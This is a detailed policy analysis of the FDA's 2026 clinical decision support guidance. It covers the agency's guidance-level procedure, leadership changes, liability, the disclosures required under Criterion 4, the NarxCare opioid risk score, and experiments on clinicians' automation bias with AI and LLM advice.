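The FDA's rules (21 CFR 10.115) divide guidance documents into two levels. Level 1 includes documents that make more than minor changes in interpretation or policy, or that deal with highly controversial issues. The agency normally has to publish a draft of a Level 1 document and consider comments before putting it into effect, which it doesn't have to do for a Level 2 document. Congress included a similar requirement in section 701(h) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, so the FDA can't avoid it just by rewriting its own rules.

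The FDA treated the January 2026 guidance as Level 2 and published no draft. According to Arnold & Porter, Commissioner Marty Makary's statements and the size of the changes suggest that the guidance belonged in Level 1. That would expose it to a challenge under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions. The firm says the FDA may instead have been right about the level, in which case the new policy is a smaller change than Makary's announcement implied.

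The best argument for Level 2 is that the FDA still interprets Criterion 3 as excluding single outputs. Danzis and Dworkin similarly describe the revisions as narrow adjustments. But the rule covers changes in policy as well as interpretation, and the FDA now exercises enforcement discretion over software that it would previously have expected to go through premarket review. *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, by Medmarc, an insurer of medical device companies, describes the result as a significant relaxation.

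Level 1 seems the better classification because the subject was controversial, even if the changes were minor. The 2022 guidance had led to two formal petitions and a critical letter from a senator.

The FDA can issue Level 1 guidance without first seeking public comment if it determines that prior public participation is "not feasible or appropriate", according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2019). CustomsMobile's copy of the rule had the same wording in August 2026. The FDA used this exception to issue guidance quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic. When it later considered issuing more guidance this way, the drug industry group PhRMA objected that the pandemic had been extraordinary and shouldn't set the normal practice, according to RAPS's *Industry advises FDA not to issue more guidances*.

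The FDA would struggle to argue that it had no time for comments on the decision support guidance, since the previous version had been in force for more than three years. Arnold & Porter found no indication that the agency had determined that the exception applied. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) did ask for public comment on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, before proposing any rules.

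Nobody appears to have challenged the 2026 guidance in court as of early December. Medmarc reported that it hadn't provoked the kind of backlash that followed the 2022 version. This may be because the companies that complained most about the old guidance benefit from the new one.

A lawsuit would more likely come from a patient group or from a company that had paid for premarket review and now competed with unreviewed products. The plaintiff would have to show that the policy harmed it, and the FDA would cite *Chaney*. If the plaintiff won, the court might set the guidance aside, and developers could lose the policy even though the FDA wanted to keep it. The agency could reduce that risk by taking comments now and reissuing the same text.

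The FDA's choice of Level 2 could also make the policy easier to withdraw. If adopting it was only a minor change, a later commissioner could argue that withdrawing it is minor too and needs no prior comment.

### Who leads the FDA now

Commissioner Makary, who announced the policy, is no longer at the agency. President Trump confirmed on May 12, 2026 that Makary was leaving and that Kyle Diamantas, the deputy commissioner for food, would become acting commissioner. Trump declined to say whether he had fired Makary (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Trump confirms Makary is out at FDA*). *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) describes the departure as a resignation.

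Diamantas has since resigned too, effective December 4. The White House had chosen Heidi Overton as permanent commissioner but dropped her nomination in November as support among Senate Republicans wavered, according to Scripps News' *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support* (2026). On November 30, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. named Sara Brenner, a physician, as the next acting commissioner. In *MAHA ally Sara Brenner becomes acting FDA chief*, Bettelheim (2026) sees little chance that the Senate will confirm a permanent commissioner before Trump's term ends.

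Brenner knows the FDA's device center, where she was chief medical officer for in vitro diagnostics. But her best-known public positions are about vaccines and don't show what she thinks about decision support software.

The FDA still lists the January 2026 guidance as final on its website and doesn't appear to have announced any plan to withdraw it. The policy lasted through Diamantas's time as acting commissioner, which suggests it didn't depend on Makary personally. But both men served under the same president, so this is weak evidence of what a new administration might do after January 2029.

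The FDA has abandoned a similar proposal before. The National Law Review noted that the agency's 2022 guidance dropped the enforcement discretion proposed in 2019. The precedent isn't exact, because the 2019 policy never took effect and the change came under a different president. Withdrawing the current policy would affect products already on sale, which might make the agency more cautious.

The FDA could also loosen its policy. According to Arnold & Porter, Makary planned in January 2026 to eliminate at least half of the FDA's guidance documents on software and digital health, and to introduce a new risk-based framework for AI. His successors may not share those plans, but if they do, a broader policy could replace this one, and some developers would no longer have to show that only one option was appropriate.

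### Liability when the FDA hasn't reviewed the software

Neither the exemption nor the single-recommendation policy protects a company from lawsuits by injured patients. Arnold & Porter expects liability for malfunctions and misinterpreted results to remain an important issue for digital health products, whether or not they need FDA review. The firm doesn't explain how courts would divide responsibility between the developer and the clinician. That depends mostly on state law, and the guidance doesn't address it.

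FDA review sometimes gives a manufacturer a defense in court. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that federal law blocks many state-law claims against devices that have gone through premarket approval, the most demanding route. Devices cleared through the usual 510(k) route generally don't get this protection. A developer whose software would otherwise have needed only a 510(k) therefore loses little protection by skipping review, but it loses the chance to tell a jury that the FDA examined the product.

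The two antibiotic programs might fare differently in court. If the single-drug program recommended the wrong antibiotic and harmed a patient, the patient's lawyer could argue that the company had sold a device without the required clearance. Some state courts accept a violation of a safety law as evidence of negligence, although federal law limits claims based solely on violations of FDA rules. The company would answer that the FDA had publicly said it wouldn't enforce those rules. But the FDA's policy doesn't bind a state court, and it's hard to predict how much weight a jury would give it. The maker of the list program can avoid this argument if its software is exempt.

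Physicians remain responsible for their own decisions under ordinary malpractice law, which generally requires them to act as a reasonably careful physician would. The conditions for avoiding FDA regulation could make it harder for them to blame the software, because both companies can say they designed their programs so that the physician could check the advice and wouldn't rely primarily on it. A physician who accepted a harmful recommendation without checking it would have to explain why, perhaps by arguing that the software hadn't provided the information needed to spot the mistake.

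## How software must let clinicians check its advice

The single-recommendation policy may still cover software that fails Criterion 3, but it doesn't cover software that fails Criterion 4. Such software is a device, and its developer has to comply with device requirements unless one of the FDA's older policies applies.

Under Criterion 4, the developer must intend the software to let health care professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations. The developer must also not intend professionals to "rely primarily" on any recommendation when diagnosing or treating a patient. The FDA says professionals should rely on their own judgment instead.

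The test is what the developer intends, so an exempt program doesn't become a device because a physician accepts every suggestion without reading the explanation. But the FDA can infer intent from a product's design. A developer that put the explanation five menus deep would find it hard to argue that it meant physicians to read it.

The "basis" for a recommendation could mean how the software works in general or why it gave this advice for this patient, and the FDA recommends that developers explain both. A physician needs the general explanation to judge whether the method is sound, and the specific one to notice errors such as an out-of-date patient weight.

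### The recommended disclosures

The FDA's list of disclosures isn't mandatory, and a developer may take another approach if it still lets clinicians review the advice independently. Most of the information can go in either the software or its labeling, such as a user manual. Facts about the individual patient belong in the software's output.

The list starts with the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients. A pediatrician who reads "for kidney specialists treating adults with kidney failure", for example, would know not to use the program for a child.

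The developer should then identify the medical information the software needs, explain in plain language how to obtain it and why it is relevant, and state any quality requirements. For example, the developer of a program that uses blood pressure might specify a reading taken after five minutes of rest, so that a nurse would know not to enter one from the ambulance.

The longest item is a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the algorithm. It has three parts:

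- **The general approach**, such as a review of clinical studies, an expert panel, a statistical model or machine learning.
- **The data**, in enough detail for clinicians to judge whether it represents their own patients. The FDA mentions disease conditions, collection sites, sex and ethnicity. Clinicians should also be able to tell whether the developer tested the algorithm on different data from the data used to build it, because a model usually looks more accurate on cases it has already seen.
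- **The results of validation studies**, including any groups of patients for whom the algorithm's performance is untested or varies widely.

Last, the output should give information about the individual patient and point out missing, corrupted or unexpected values, such as a recorded weight of 700 kilograms. In one of the FDA's examples, a program that uses step counts to monitor lung disease compares the patient's average with those of similar people. It also warns the clinician if several days of data are missing or the counts vary a lot from day to day.

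Criterion 4 doesn't set a minimum level of accuracy. A developer that says its program performs poorly in patients over 80 has given clinicians useful information, and they have to decide what to do about it.

Two of the FDA's examples show that disclosures can determine whether software is a device. Both programs search a database of clinical studies and rank approved treatments for a patient, one for cancer and the other for depression. Both clearly identify their purpose, users, patients and inputs, and neither is for urgent decisions. The cancer program can be exempt because it also gives the oncologist the full study reports, a short summary of each study's strength and the reasons for the ranking. It also identifies the studies that best match the patient and shows the warnings from each drug's label. The depression program is a device because it doesn't provide the full reports, identify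 the best-matching studies or show the warnings.

The developer of the depression program could probably fix this without changing the algorithm. A fix may be harder when the developer can't trace a program's recommendation to particular studies, a problem that large language models make worse.

The FDA adds that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their explanations work. For example, a company could give 20 nurses a case in which the program has used the wrong kidney test result and see how many find the error from the screen.

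### What the 2026 wording changed

In 2022 the FDA asked for a summary of the "logic or methods" behind the recommendations. It now asks for a summary of the "general approach", at a level of detail that suits the user and the setting. It gives the logic or methods only as an example of what the summary could include.

The FDA also added advice that developers should avoid "information overload" by putting the information that matters most to the decision first and making further detail available as appropriate. A nurse in a busy clinic might see three lines and a link to more detail, while a specialist preparing for a weekly case meeting might want the whole validation study.

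This is an improvement for users because the 2022 text called for plain-language background on the inputs, logic or methods, datasets and validation, but didn't include advice on which to show first. A cautious developer could have put all of it on one screen, and few physicians would have read it.

The new wording may also help developers protect trade secrets and describe complicated AI. The law firm Polsinelli, in the National Law Review, reported doubts about whether developers of sophisticated AI tools could practically provide the details in the 2022 list. The firm thinks developers may now have more ways to meet Criterion 4. But the benefit for trade secrets is probably limited, because neither version calls for source code or exact formulas, and both call for adequate background information even if the software is proprietary.

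Clinicians may learn too little about a program to notice a bad recommendation. Suppose one predicts which patients will return to the hospital and gives the most weight to the number of earlier admissions. A physician who knows this can discount a high score for a patient whose admissions were all for a broken leg that has since healed. Describing the program as "a statistical model trained on hospital records" fairly summarizes the general approach, but it wouldn't help the physician decide when to discount a score.

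Other parts of the guidance limit this risk by giving developers reason to keep explaining their software's logic despite the new wording. The FDA still says that clinicians will better understand a recommendation if they clearly understand how the logic applied to the patient. In one of its examples, a mammogram program trained on 100,000 cases still fails Criterion 4, partly because clinicians can't see which variables had the most influence.

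Moving details behind a link is probably more dangerous, because the developer decides which information matters most. A company might sincerely believe that a limitation affecting 2% of patients belongs in the manual, but it may be the most important fact about the program for those patients.

### A sample disclosure

The table shows a disclosure that a company could use for a simple calculator that estimates the risk of a foot ulcer in patients with diabetes. The numbers are invented.

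| Where it appears | Text | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Result screen | Risk of a foot ulcer in the next two years: 16%. Main reasons: a previous ulcer and reduced feeling in both feet. | The basis for this patient's result |
| Result screen | Foot pulses not recorded. This estimate assumes they are normal. If they are absent, the risk is about 24%. | Missing information |
| Result screen | For clinicians planning routine foot care for adults with diabetes. Do not use for a patient who has an ulcer or infection now. | Purpose, users and patients |
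| Linked page | Inputs: age, previous ulcers, feeling (nylon filament test in the past year) and foot pulses (checked by hand). Published studies link each one to ulcers. | Inputs, how to obtain them and why they matter |
| Linked page | A statistical model combines the four inputs. A previous ulcer has the largest effect. | General approach |
| Linked page | We built the model from the records of 8,000 patients at 12 clinics in Ohio. 54% were men and 81% were white. | Data |
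| Linked page | We tested it on 3,000 patients at five other clinics. Of those with an estimated risk of 10% to 20%, 15% developed an ulcer. We have not tested it in patients on dialysis. Read the full study. | Validation and limits |

The result screen shows the facts a clinician could act on immediately, such as the missing pulse check. The dialysis warning is on the linked page because it doesn't apply to most patients. If the record showed that a patient was on dialysis, a well-designed calculator would move the warning to the result screen.

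A calculator that displayed only "AI risk assessment: high" would give the clinician nothing to check. With the full disclosure, it would probably meet Criterion 4, but it still wouldn't be exempt, because a single risk score fails Criterion 3. The company would have to rely on the FDA's enforcement discretion.

### Time pressure and the level of automation

In 2022, under Criterion 3, the FDA also considered how automated the software was and how urgent the clinician's decision was, to decide whether the software informed the clinician's judgment or replaced it. In 2026 it considers both factors under Criterion 4, to decide whether the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice.

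Law firms described this change differently. According to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026), the FDA removed its discussion of automation bias and urgent decisions, which expanded the ways clinicians could use software without it counting as a device. Cooley wrote that the FDA had moved its discussion of automation bias to Criterion 4 and now analyzed urgent decisions under both Criteria 3 and 4.

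Cooley is right about automation bias. The FDA still defines it, in nearly the same words, at the end of its discussion of Criterion 4, and still says the bias increases when a decision is urgent. Sheppard Mullin is correct only that the discussion no longer appears under Criterion 3. Cooley's description of urgent decisions matched the January 6 text but not the correction the FDA issued nine days after Cooley wrote.

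Some of the FDA's examples could still cause confusion. In them, the FDA says that software fails "Criterion 3 or 4" because it gives a specific output and supports an urgent decision, without saying which reason belongs to which criterion. The example of an insulin calculator for patients makes this clear, because the FDA counts its urgency only under Criterion 4. Under Criterion 3, the FDA now considers only whether the user is a professional, whether the software gives a specific output, and whether it replaces or directs the professional's judgment.

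The move doesn't appear to change any product's status. The 2022 guidance already said that software for urgent decisions failed Criterion 4 as well as Criterion 3, and failing any one criterion makes software a device. The FDA still lists as devices the eleven examples that had failed Criterion 3 for supporting urgent decisions, and it has added Criterion 4 to the reasons.

The FDA's legal argument about urgency is stronger under Criterion 4 than it was under Criterion 3, though. The word "recommendations" in Criterion 3 doesn't imply anything about time, since people make urgent recommendations every day. But a clinician needs time to review the basis for advice, so urgency is clearly relevant to Criterion 4. Critics can still object that a physician could study how a program works before an emergency and then need only a few seconds to check the patient's details. The FDA doesn't address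 this objection.

Cooley also objected that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work, and that the FDA still relies on a 2004 paper from an aerospace organization. Researchers have since run experiments with clinicians, but the FDA cites none of them.

The level of automation is harder to apply than urgency because the guidance names it as a factor without saying what counts as a high level or how much it matters. The guidance no longer explains it by contrasting software that gives a single answer with software that gives a list.

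The FDA can't mean that giving a single answer is enough to fail Criterion 4, because the programs covered by the single-recommendation policy all meet that criterion, according to Faruq and Deoras. The factor is more likely to count against software that carries out its own advice unless someone stops it. For instance, a program that fills in a prescription and sends it after 30 seconds gives the physician less chance to review it than one that waits for a signature.

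### How much time is enough

The FDA doesn't set a minimum number of minutes or hours for review. The 24 hours in its cardiovascular example refer to when a heart attack or other event might occur, not how long the clinician has to respond. Cooley instead summarized the guidance as excluding software that requires an immediate response, "e.g., within 24 hours".

The clinical setting doesn't determine whether software is time-critical. Standard order sets for admitting patients to critical care meet the first three criteria and can be exempt if they also meet Criterion 4. Yet the FDA calls the heart failure program in its example time-critical, although the program can work from daily readings at home and the FDA doesn't say how far ahead it predicts.

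The FDA's reason for excluding urgent software suggests a more useful test, comparing the time a clinician needs for review with the time the decision can wait. A physician who needs five minutes to check a recommendation has enough time if the decision can safely wait until the afternoon, but even a one-minute review is too long when a patient has stopped breathing. The agency hasn't adopted this test, but a developer could use it to explain why its product isn't time-critical. The test would also give developers a reason to write shorter explanations.

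### An alarm for sepsis

Suppose a hospital program checks a patient's temperature, white blood cell count and recent diagnoses for early signs of sepsis. When it finds a likely case, it sounds an alarm and sends the nurse a message that the patient probably has sepsis.

The program's inputs are ordinary medical information unless it analyzes frequent readings from a bedside monitor. The program fails Criterion 3 because it gives a specific diagnosis, and Criterion 4 because its alarm supports an urgent decision. The FDA's list of devices includes a nearly identical product.

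The developer might try several changes:

- **Explaining the alarm better.** The message could show every input and link to the validation study. This would make the program safer to use, but in the FDA's view the nurse still wouldn't have time to review it all.
- **Listing other diagnoses.** If the message also suggested dehydration and a blood clot in the lung, the program could meet Criterion 3. It would still fail Criterion 4.
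- **Removing the alarm.** A silent message about a patient who probably has sepsis now would have the same problem, because the decision is just as urgent.
- **Predicting a less immediate risk.** Before a planned operation, the program could estimate a patient's risk of serious infection over the following month. The surgeon would have days to review the estimate, so the program might qualify for enforcement discretion.

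The last option is a different product that wouldn't help a nurse find a patient who is getting worse. A company that wants to sell a sepsis alarm should therefore plan on premarket review.

The FDA explicitly names sepsis in its published examples, so the developer's business would depend on persuading the agency or a court to reject one of them. The developer's best counterargument is that sepsis is urgent but often leaves time to read an explanation. Treatment guidelines have allowed up to three hours to investigate possible sepsis before giving antibiotics, if the patient isn't in shock. A physician could read a good explanation in two minutes and still have plenty of time. This argument is reasonable, and it shows why a fixed list of urgent conditions is a crude test.

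When clinicians have to act before they can check the software, they depend on its accuracy, so it also makes sense for someone to examine that accuracy in a premarket review.

### A proprietary opioid risk score

Bamboo Health's NarxCare is a harder case. It analyzes state databases of prescriptions for controlled substances, such as opioids and sedatives. Its outputs include an Overdose Risk Score from 000 to 999 for each patient. Clinicians may see NarxCare's scores next to a patient's height, weight and allergies (Buonora et al., 2023, *Clinicians' Perspective on NarxCare*).

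In 2023 the Center for U.S. Policy, a nonprofit, petitioned the FDA to declare NarxCare a misbranded medical device and have it removed from the market. The petition claimed that the software had "altered the practice of medicine" and denied patients treatment they might need, according to Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* (2023). Anson reports in *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market* that Lynn Webster, a pain specialist at the Center, complained that physicians couldn't find out what went into the score and so couldn't make their own judgments. Her complaint is essentially that the software fails Criterion 4.

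The FDA rejected the petition that July on procedural grounds, so it didn't decide whether NarxCare is a device. According to Inside Health Policy, the agency said a citizen petition can't lead to enforcement action but said it would investigate the matter. It doesn't appear to have announced a result.

Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023), published two months later, answers much of Webster's complaint. The table compares its account of the Overdose Risk Score with the FDA's list.

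| Disclosure | Bamboo Health's account | Enough for Criterion 4? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, users and patients | Indicates the likelihood of accidental overdose death, for clinicians who prescribe or dispense drugs; doesn't precisely define the patients | Mostly |
| Inputs | Nine, all from prescription records, in order of weight | Yes |
| General approach | Logistic regression, a common statistical method, comparing people who died of an overdose with people who didn't | Yes |
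| Data | More than 5,000 deaths and 500,000 other patients in one Midwestern state, 2013–2016; gives age, sex and urban or rural location, but not ethnicity | Partly |
| Validation | Results from that state and from a second one | Partly, because some figures are misleading |
| Individual patient | No score if an input is missing; general warnings about other risk factors; describes no breakdown of the patient's score | Doubtful |

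The total opioid dose over the past year carries the most weight, roughly 25% to 30%. Other inputs include the number of pharmacies and prescribers the patient has used. Bamboo Health also warns that some drugs for treating opioid addiction count toward the dose. A patient doing well on such a drug could therefore have a high score, and a physician needs to know that to interpret the score properly.

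The validation results are harder to interpret. Bamboo Health reports a precision of 75%, which normally means that 75% of flagged patients have the outcome. A physician could easily conclude that three out of four patients with a high score will die of an overdose.

That would be badly wrong. The company also reports that the model flagged 57% of the people who died and correctly cleared 81% of those who didn't, so it wrongly flagged 19%. Among 100 people who died and 100 who didn't, it would flag 57 and 19 respectively, so 75% of those flagged would be people who died. The reported precision therefore appears to be calculated as if half of all patients die. The training data had about 100 survivors for every death, and at that ratio the precision would be only about 3%. Even among patients in that data with scores of 600 or more, about 11% had died.

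The results from the second state are worse. The model flagged 63% of the people who died but also 59% of those who didn't, which is barely better than chance. Very high scores were still informative, since patients who scored 600 or more had about four times the odds of death of those who scored below 200. Bamboo Health points out that illegal opioids, which don't appear in prescription records, had by then become a much larger cause of overdose deaths. The company deserves credit for publishing these results, and publishing even poor results helps it meet Criterion 4.

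Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) also tried to rebuild the score in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, using the published inputs to train models on California's prescription database and a large set of insurance claims. The models' precision ranged from 1% to 32%, far below 75%. The researchers suggested that Bamboo Health might have used undisclosed inputs or processing steps, but acknowledged that their own models predicted outcomes such as treatment for opioid addiction instead of overdose deaths.

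A simpler explanation for the gap may be how common the outcome was in each group. About 1% of patients in the California data had it, compared with about 11% in the insurance data. A model with Bamboo Health's reported error rates would have a precision of about 3% in the first group and 27% in the second, which is within the range that Wang and colleagues found. Their results are therefore weak evidence of hidden inputs and better evidence that even specialists can easily misread the published figures, which is itself a problem under Criterion 4.

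Wang and colleagues also write that the FDA explicitly says risk scores fail Criterion 3. The FDA deleted that statement from its guidance in January 2026, but a single score still fails the criterion, so the Overdose Risk Score is probably a device. Whether the FDA would choose not to regulate it as one depends mainly on Criterion 4 and on whether giving clinicians this single score is clinically appropriate.

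Time pressure probably isn't an obstacle, because a decision about refilling a painkiller can usually wait a few minutes. Reliance is a bigger concern. Bamboo Health says the score should aid medical decisions and not be the "sole justification" for giving or refusing a drug. But the Act is stricter, because it requires that the developer not intend clinicians to rely *primarily* on the software. A pharmacist who based a refusal almost entirely on the score, with one minor additional reason, would comply with Bamboo Health's warning but still be relying primarily on the score.

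Bamboo Health's 2023 document calls the score an indicator of the likelihood of death, but its *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions* now says that the score doesn't predict overdose deaths and gives no specific treatment directives. The more cautious wording is unlikely to matter much to the FDA if clinicians still receive a number derived from a comparison with people who died. The newer page also mentions ten inputs instead of nine, so the 2023 document may not describe the current model. Bamboo Health says it gives its clients the inputs and weights, but a client may be a state agency or a pharmacy chain, whereas Criterion 4 concerns the clinician who uses the score.

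Bamboo Health could fix the most serious gap fairly easily. In a logistic regression, each input adds to or subtracts from the result separately, so the software could show, for example, that a score is high mainly because the patient was prescribed an addiction drug and used two pharmacies. The physician could then check both facts against the prescription record. Since the company already discloses the weights to clients, this would reveal few additional trade secrets.

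## Whether clinicians catch wrong advice

Criterion 4 rests on the assumption that clinicians who can review the basis for a recommendation will judge it for themselves. Researchers have tested this by giving clinicians software that is sometimes wrong and measuring how often they follow its advice. Clinicians usually made better decisions with good software, but they also accepted many of its mistakes. Explanations helped in some experiments but not others.

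### Biased predictions, with and without explanations

For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read written cases about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the patients' test results and chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible.

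Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. They then saw predictions from an ordinary AI model for some patients and, for others, from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw an explanation, which was a heatmap marking the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

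The ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them. Explanations recovered about two of the eleven points lost with the biased models. That difference could be due to chance, but the results don't rule out a benefit of up to seven points.

Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that some heatmaps highlighted features irrelevant to pneumonia, such as low bone density in patients over 80. These features could have alerted clinicians to the problem, but the heatmaps didn't prevent the drop in accuracy.

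This is weaker evidence against Criterion 4 than it first appears. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model but not why, whereas the FDA recommends a plain-language account of the method and its limits. Clinicians might have spotted the bias immediately if they had read one sentence explaining that the model gives great weight to age. Software that analyzes X-rays also fails Criterion 1, so it couldn't be exempt even if it met Criterion 4.

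Heatmap-style explanations may add little even when the AI is good. A review called *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and only to 88.5% when they also saw a visual explanation.

Experience offers some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong, so these figures don't predict error rates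 in a hospital. But the difference between the groups matters for the exemption because it covers newly licensed professionals and senior specialists alike.

### Planted errors in a language model's advice

More recent experiments have used large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on large amounts of text to generate text in answer to a prompt. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional resources as they wished. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

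Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the altered advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the scores cover all six cases, as they appear to, and the planted errors caused the whole difference, physicians given the altered advice scored about 28 points lower on the three cases where it was wrong.

The trial compared wrong advice with correct advice, so it doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better with no AI. Jabbour and colleagues did make that comparison and found that biased advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a similar result from a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below its starting level.

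Training and the freedom to ignore the AI were not enough to protect the physicians in Pakistan from its mistakes. However, they saw recommendations from a general chatbot, not from software with the disclosures that the FDA recommends. The trial is better evidence that clinicians need help catching mistakes than of which kind of help works.

### When the sources seem to support a wrong answer

One obvious way to help clinicians is to show them where the advice came from. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a dermatology program that answers a question and shows the guideline and textbook passages it used. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw the program's answer and its sources. They had to judge whether each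 passage supported the program's answer before deciding whether to change their own.

This is close to the independent review that Criterion 4 describes. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

The results were much worse when the program was wrong and its sources looked convincing. In 48 cases, the physician started with the right answer and the program disagreed. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the passages supported the program, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

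The experiment required the physicians to review the sources, so in those 23 cases they had read them and still drawn the wrong conclusion. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the fact that makes an answer correct. For example, a page on treating rosacea might seem to support a recommended cream even if nothing on it shows that the cream suits the patient's type.

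The researchers didn't randomly assign good and bad sources, so they can't show that the sources caused physicians to switch. A physician who already doubted their answer may have been quicker to see support for a different one. The physicians also didn't see the guideline and textbook titles, which they might normally use to judge a source. Because no group reconsidered its answers without the program, some of the overall improvement may have come from thinking again.

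Even so, the experiment reveals a weakness in the idea that showing sources is enough, because physicians can reject a poor argument more easily than a plausible one.

### One answer or a list

In 2022 the FDA argued that automation bias may be more likely when software gives a single answer than when it gives a list. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) bears directly on this claim. The researchers asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan, and randomly assigned each radiologist to work without an LLM or to see GPT-4's advice in one of three formats.

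| Format of the advice | Accuracy of the LLM alone | Change in radiologists' accuracy, compared with no LLM | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses, most likely first, with a short reason for each | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% for the first diagnosis |
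| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

The last column gives ranges because the results depended on whether the LLM's explanation was also wrong. Radiologists who saw a list followed a wrong first diagnosis at least twice as often as those who saw a single diagnosis, the opposite of what one would expect from the FDA's argument. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that radiologists can mistake a list of five diagnoses for a complete one and stop thinking of others.

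The format that helped radiologists most, a single diagnosis with detailed reasoning, fails Criterion 3. Of the three formats, only the list could meet that criterion, leaving aside the scans, which fail Criterion 1.

But the formats are hard to compare, because they differed in how much they explained as well as in how many diagnoses they gave, and the LLM made different mistakes in each. Its accuracy over the 20 cases implies five wrong answers in the first format, seven in the second and four in the third, so the list group may have scored badly partly because the wrong answers it saw were harder to spot. When the researchers kept only the cases that the LLM got right in every format or wrong in every format, the list group scored 96%, the step-by-step group 94% and the single-diagnosis group 90%. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared, but this analysis also dropped the cases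 in which the format was most likely to matter.

The experiment suggests that the FDA was right to drop its sentences linking automation bias to single outputs, though it doesn't show that lists are harmful. It also doesn't settle whether the 2026 policy is right to treat cases with one clinically appropriate option differently from cases with several, because the researchers didn't compare the two.

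### More explanation and more time

Seeing an LLM's step-by-step reasoning doesn't always help clinicians catch its wrong advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports an experiment on rare blood diseases in which physicians answered alone, then saw an LLM's answer, and finally saw its reasoning. When the LLM's answer was biased, the physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse after they saw it, and seeing the reasoning didn't reduce the effect. The estimates are extremely imprecise and indicate little more than the direction of the effect.

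The order may explain why this result differs from that of Spitzer and colleagues, whose radiologists saw the diagnosis and reasoning together. Physicians who have already accepted an answer may read the reasoning as confirmation. If so, the FDA's advice to put the most important information first and further detail behind a link could make wrong advice harder to catch, because clinicians would see the recommendation before most of the evidence against it. None of these experiments tested that layered format.

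There is even less evidence on whether having more time helps clinicians catch wrong advice. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) reports that physicians under time pressure prioritized preventive care faster but less consistently. That experiment didn't test whether they could catch wrong advice. None of the trials described here gave some clinicians a few seconds and others several minutes to review the same mistake.

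The trials show that a reasonable amount of time isn't enough to ensure that physicians catch wrong advice. The physicians in Pakistan had about 12 minutes per case, while Chanda and colleagues expected theirs to need less than two minutes per question. Both groups followed wrong advice, but their tasks were too different to compare their error rates meaningfully.

An experiment that varied how long clinicians had to review advice could show how much time is enough. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its advice becomes harder to check. This finding supports considering how hard the advice is to check when judging whether clinicians have enough time.

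### Whether clinicians do better with AI than without it

Experiments with deliberate errors show what happens when software is wrong, but a hospital also needs to know how often the software is wrong and how many mistakes clinicians make without it. Trials comparing clinicians with and without software have had more encouraging results, especially in recent trials.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found little benefit from giving physicians an LLM. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians in that trial scored 76% with an LLM and 74% with conventional resources alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarized in *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians did better with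 AI than with conventional resources, whether they used it for a first or second opinion, but they didn't clearly outperform the AI alone.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; expanded 2026) studied treatment plans as well as diagnoses. In the study, 101 US generalist physicians each worked on six cases based on real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. For some cases the physicians could use GPT-5.4, and for others only internet searches and standard references. Their plans were modestly better with AI, but they often left out good recommendations from the AI. If they had adopted all of its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and the AI's.

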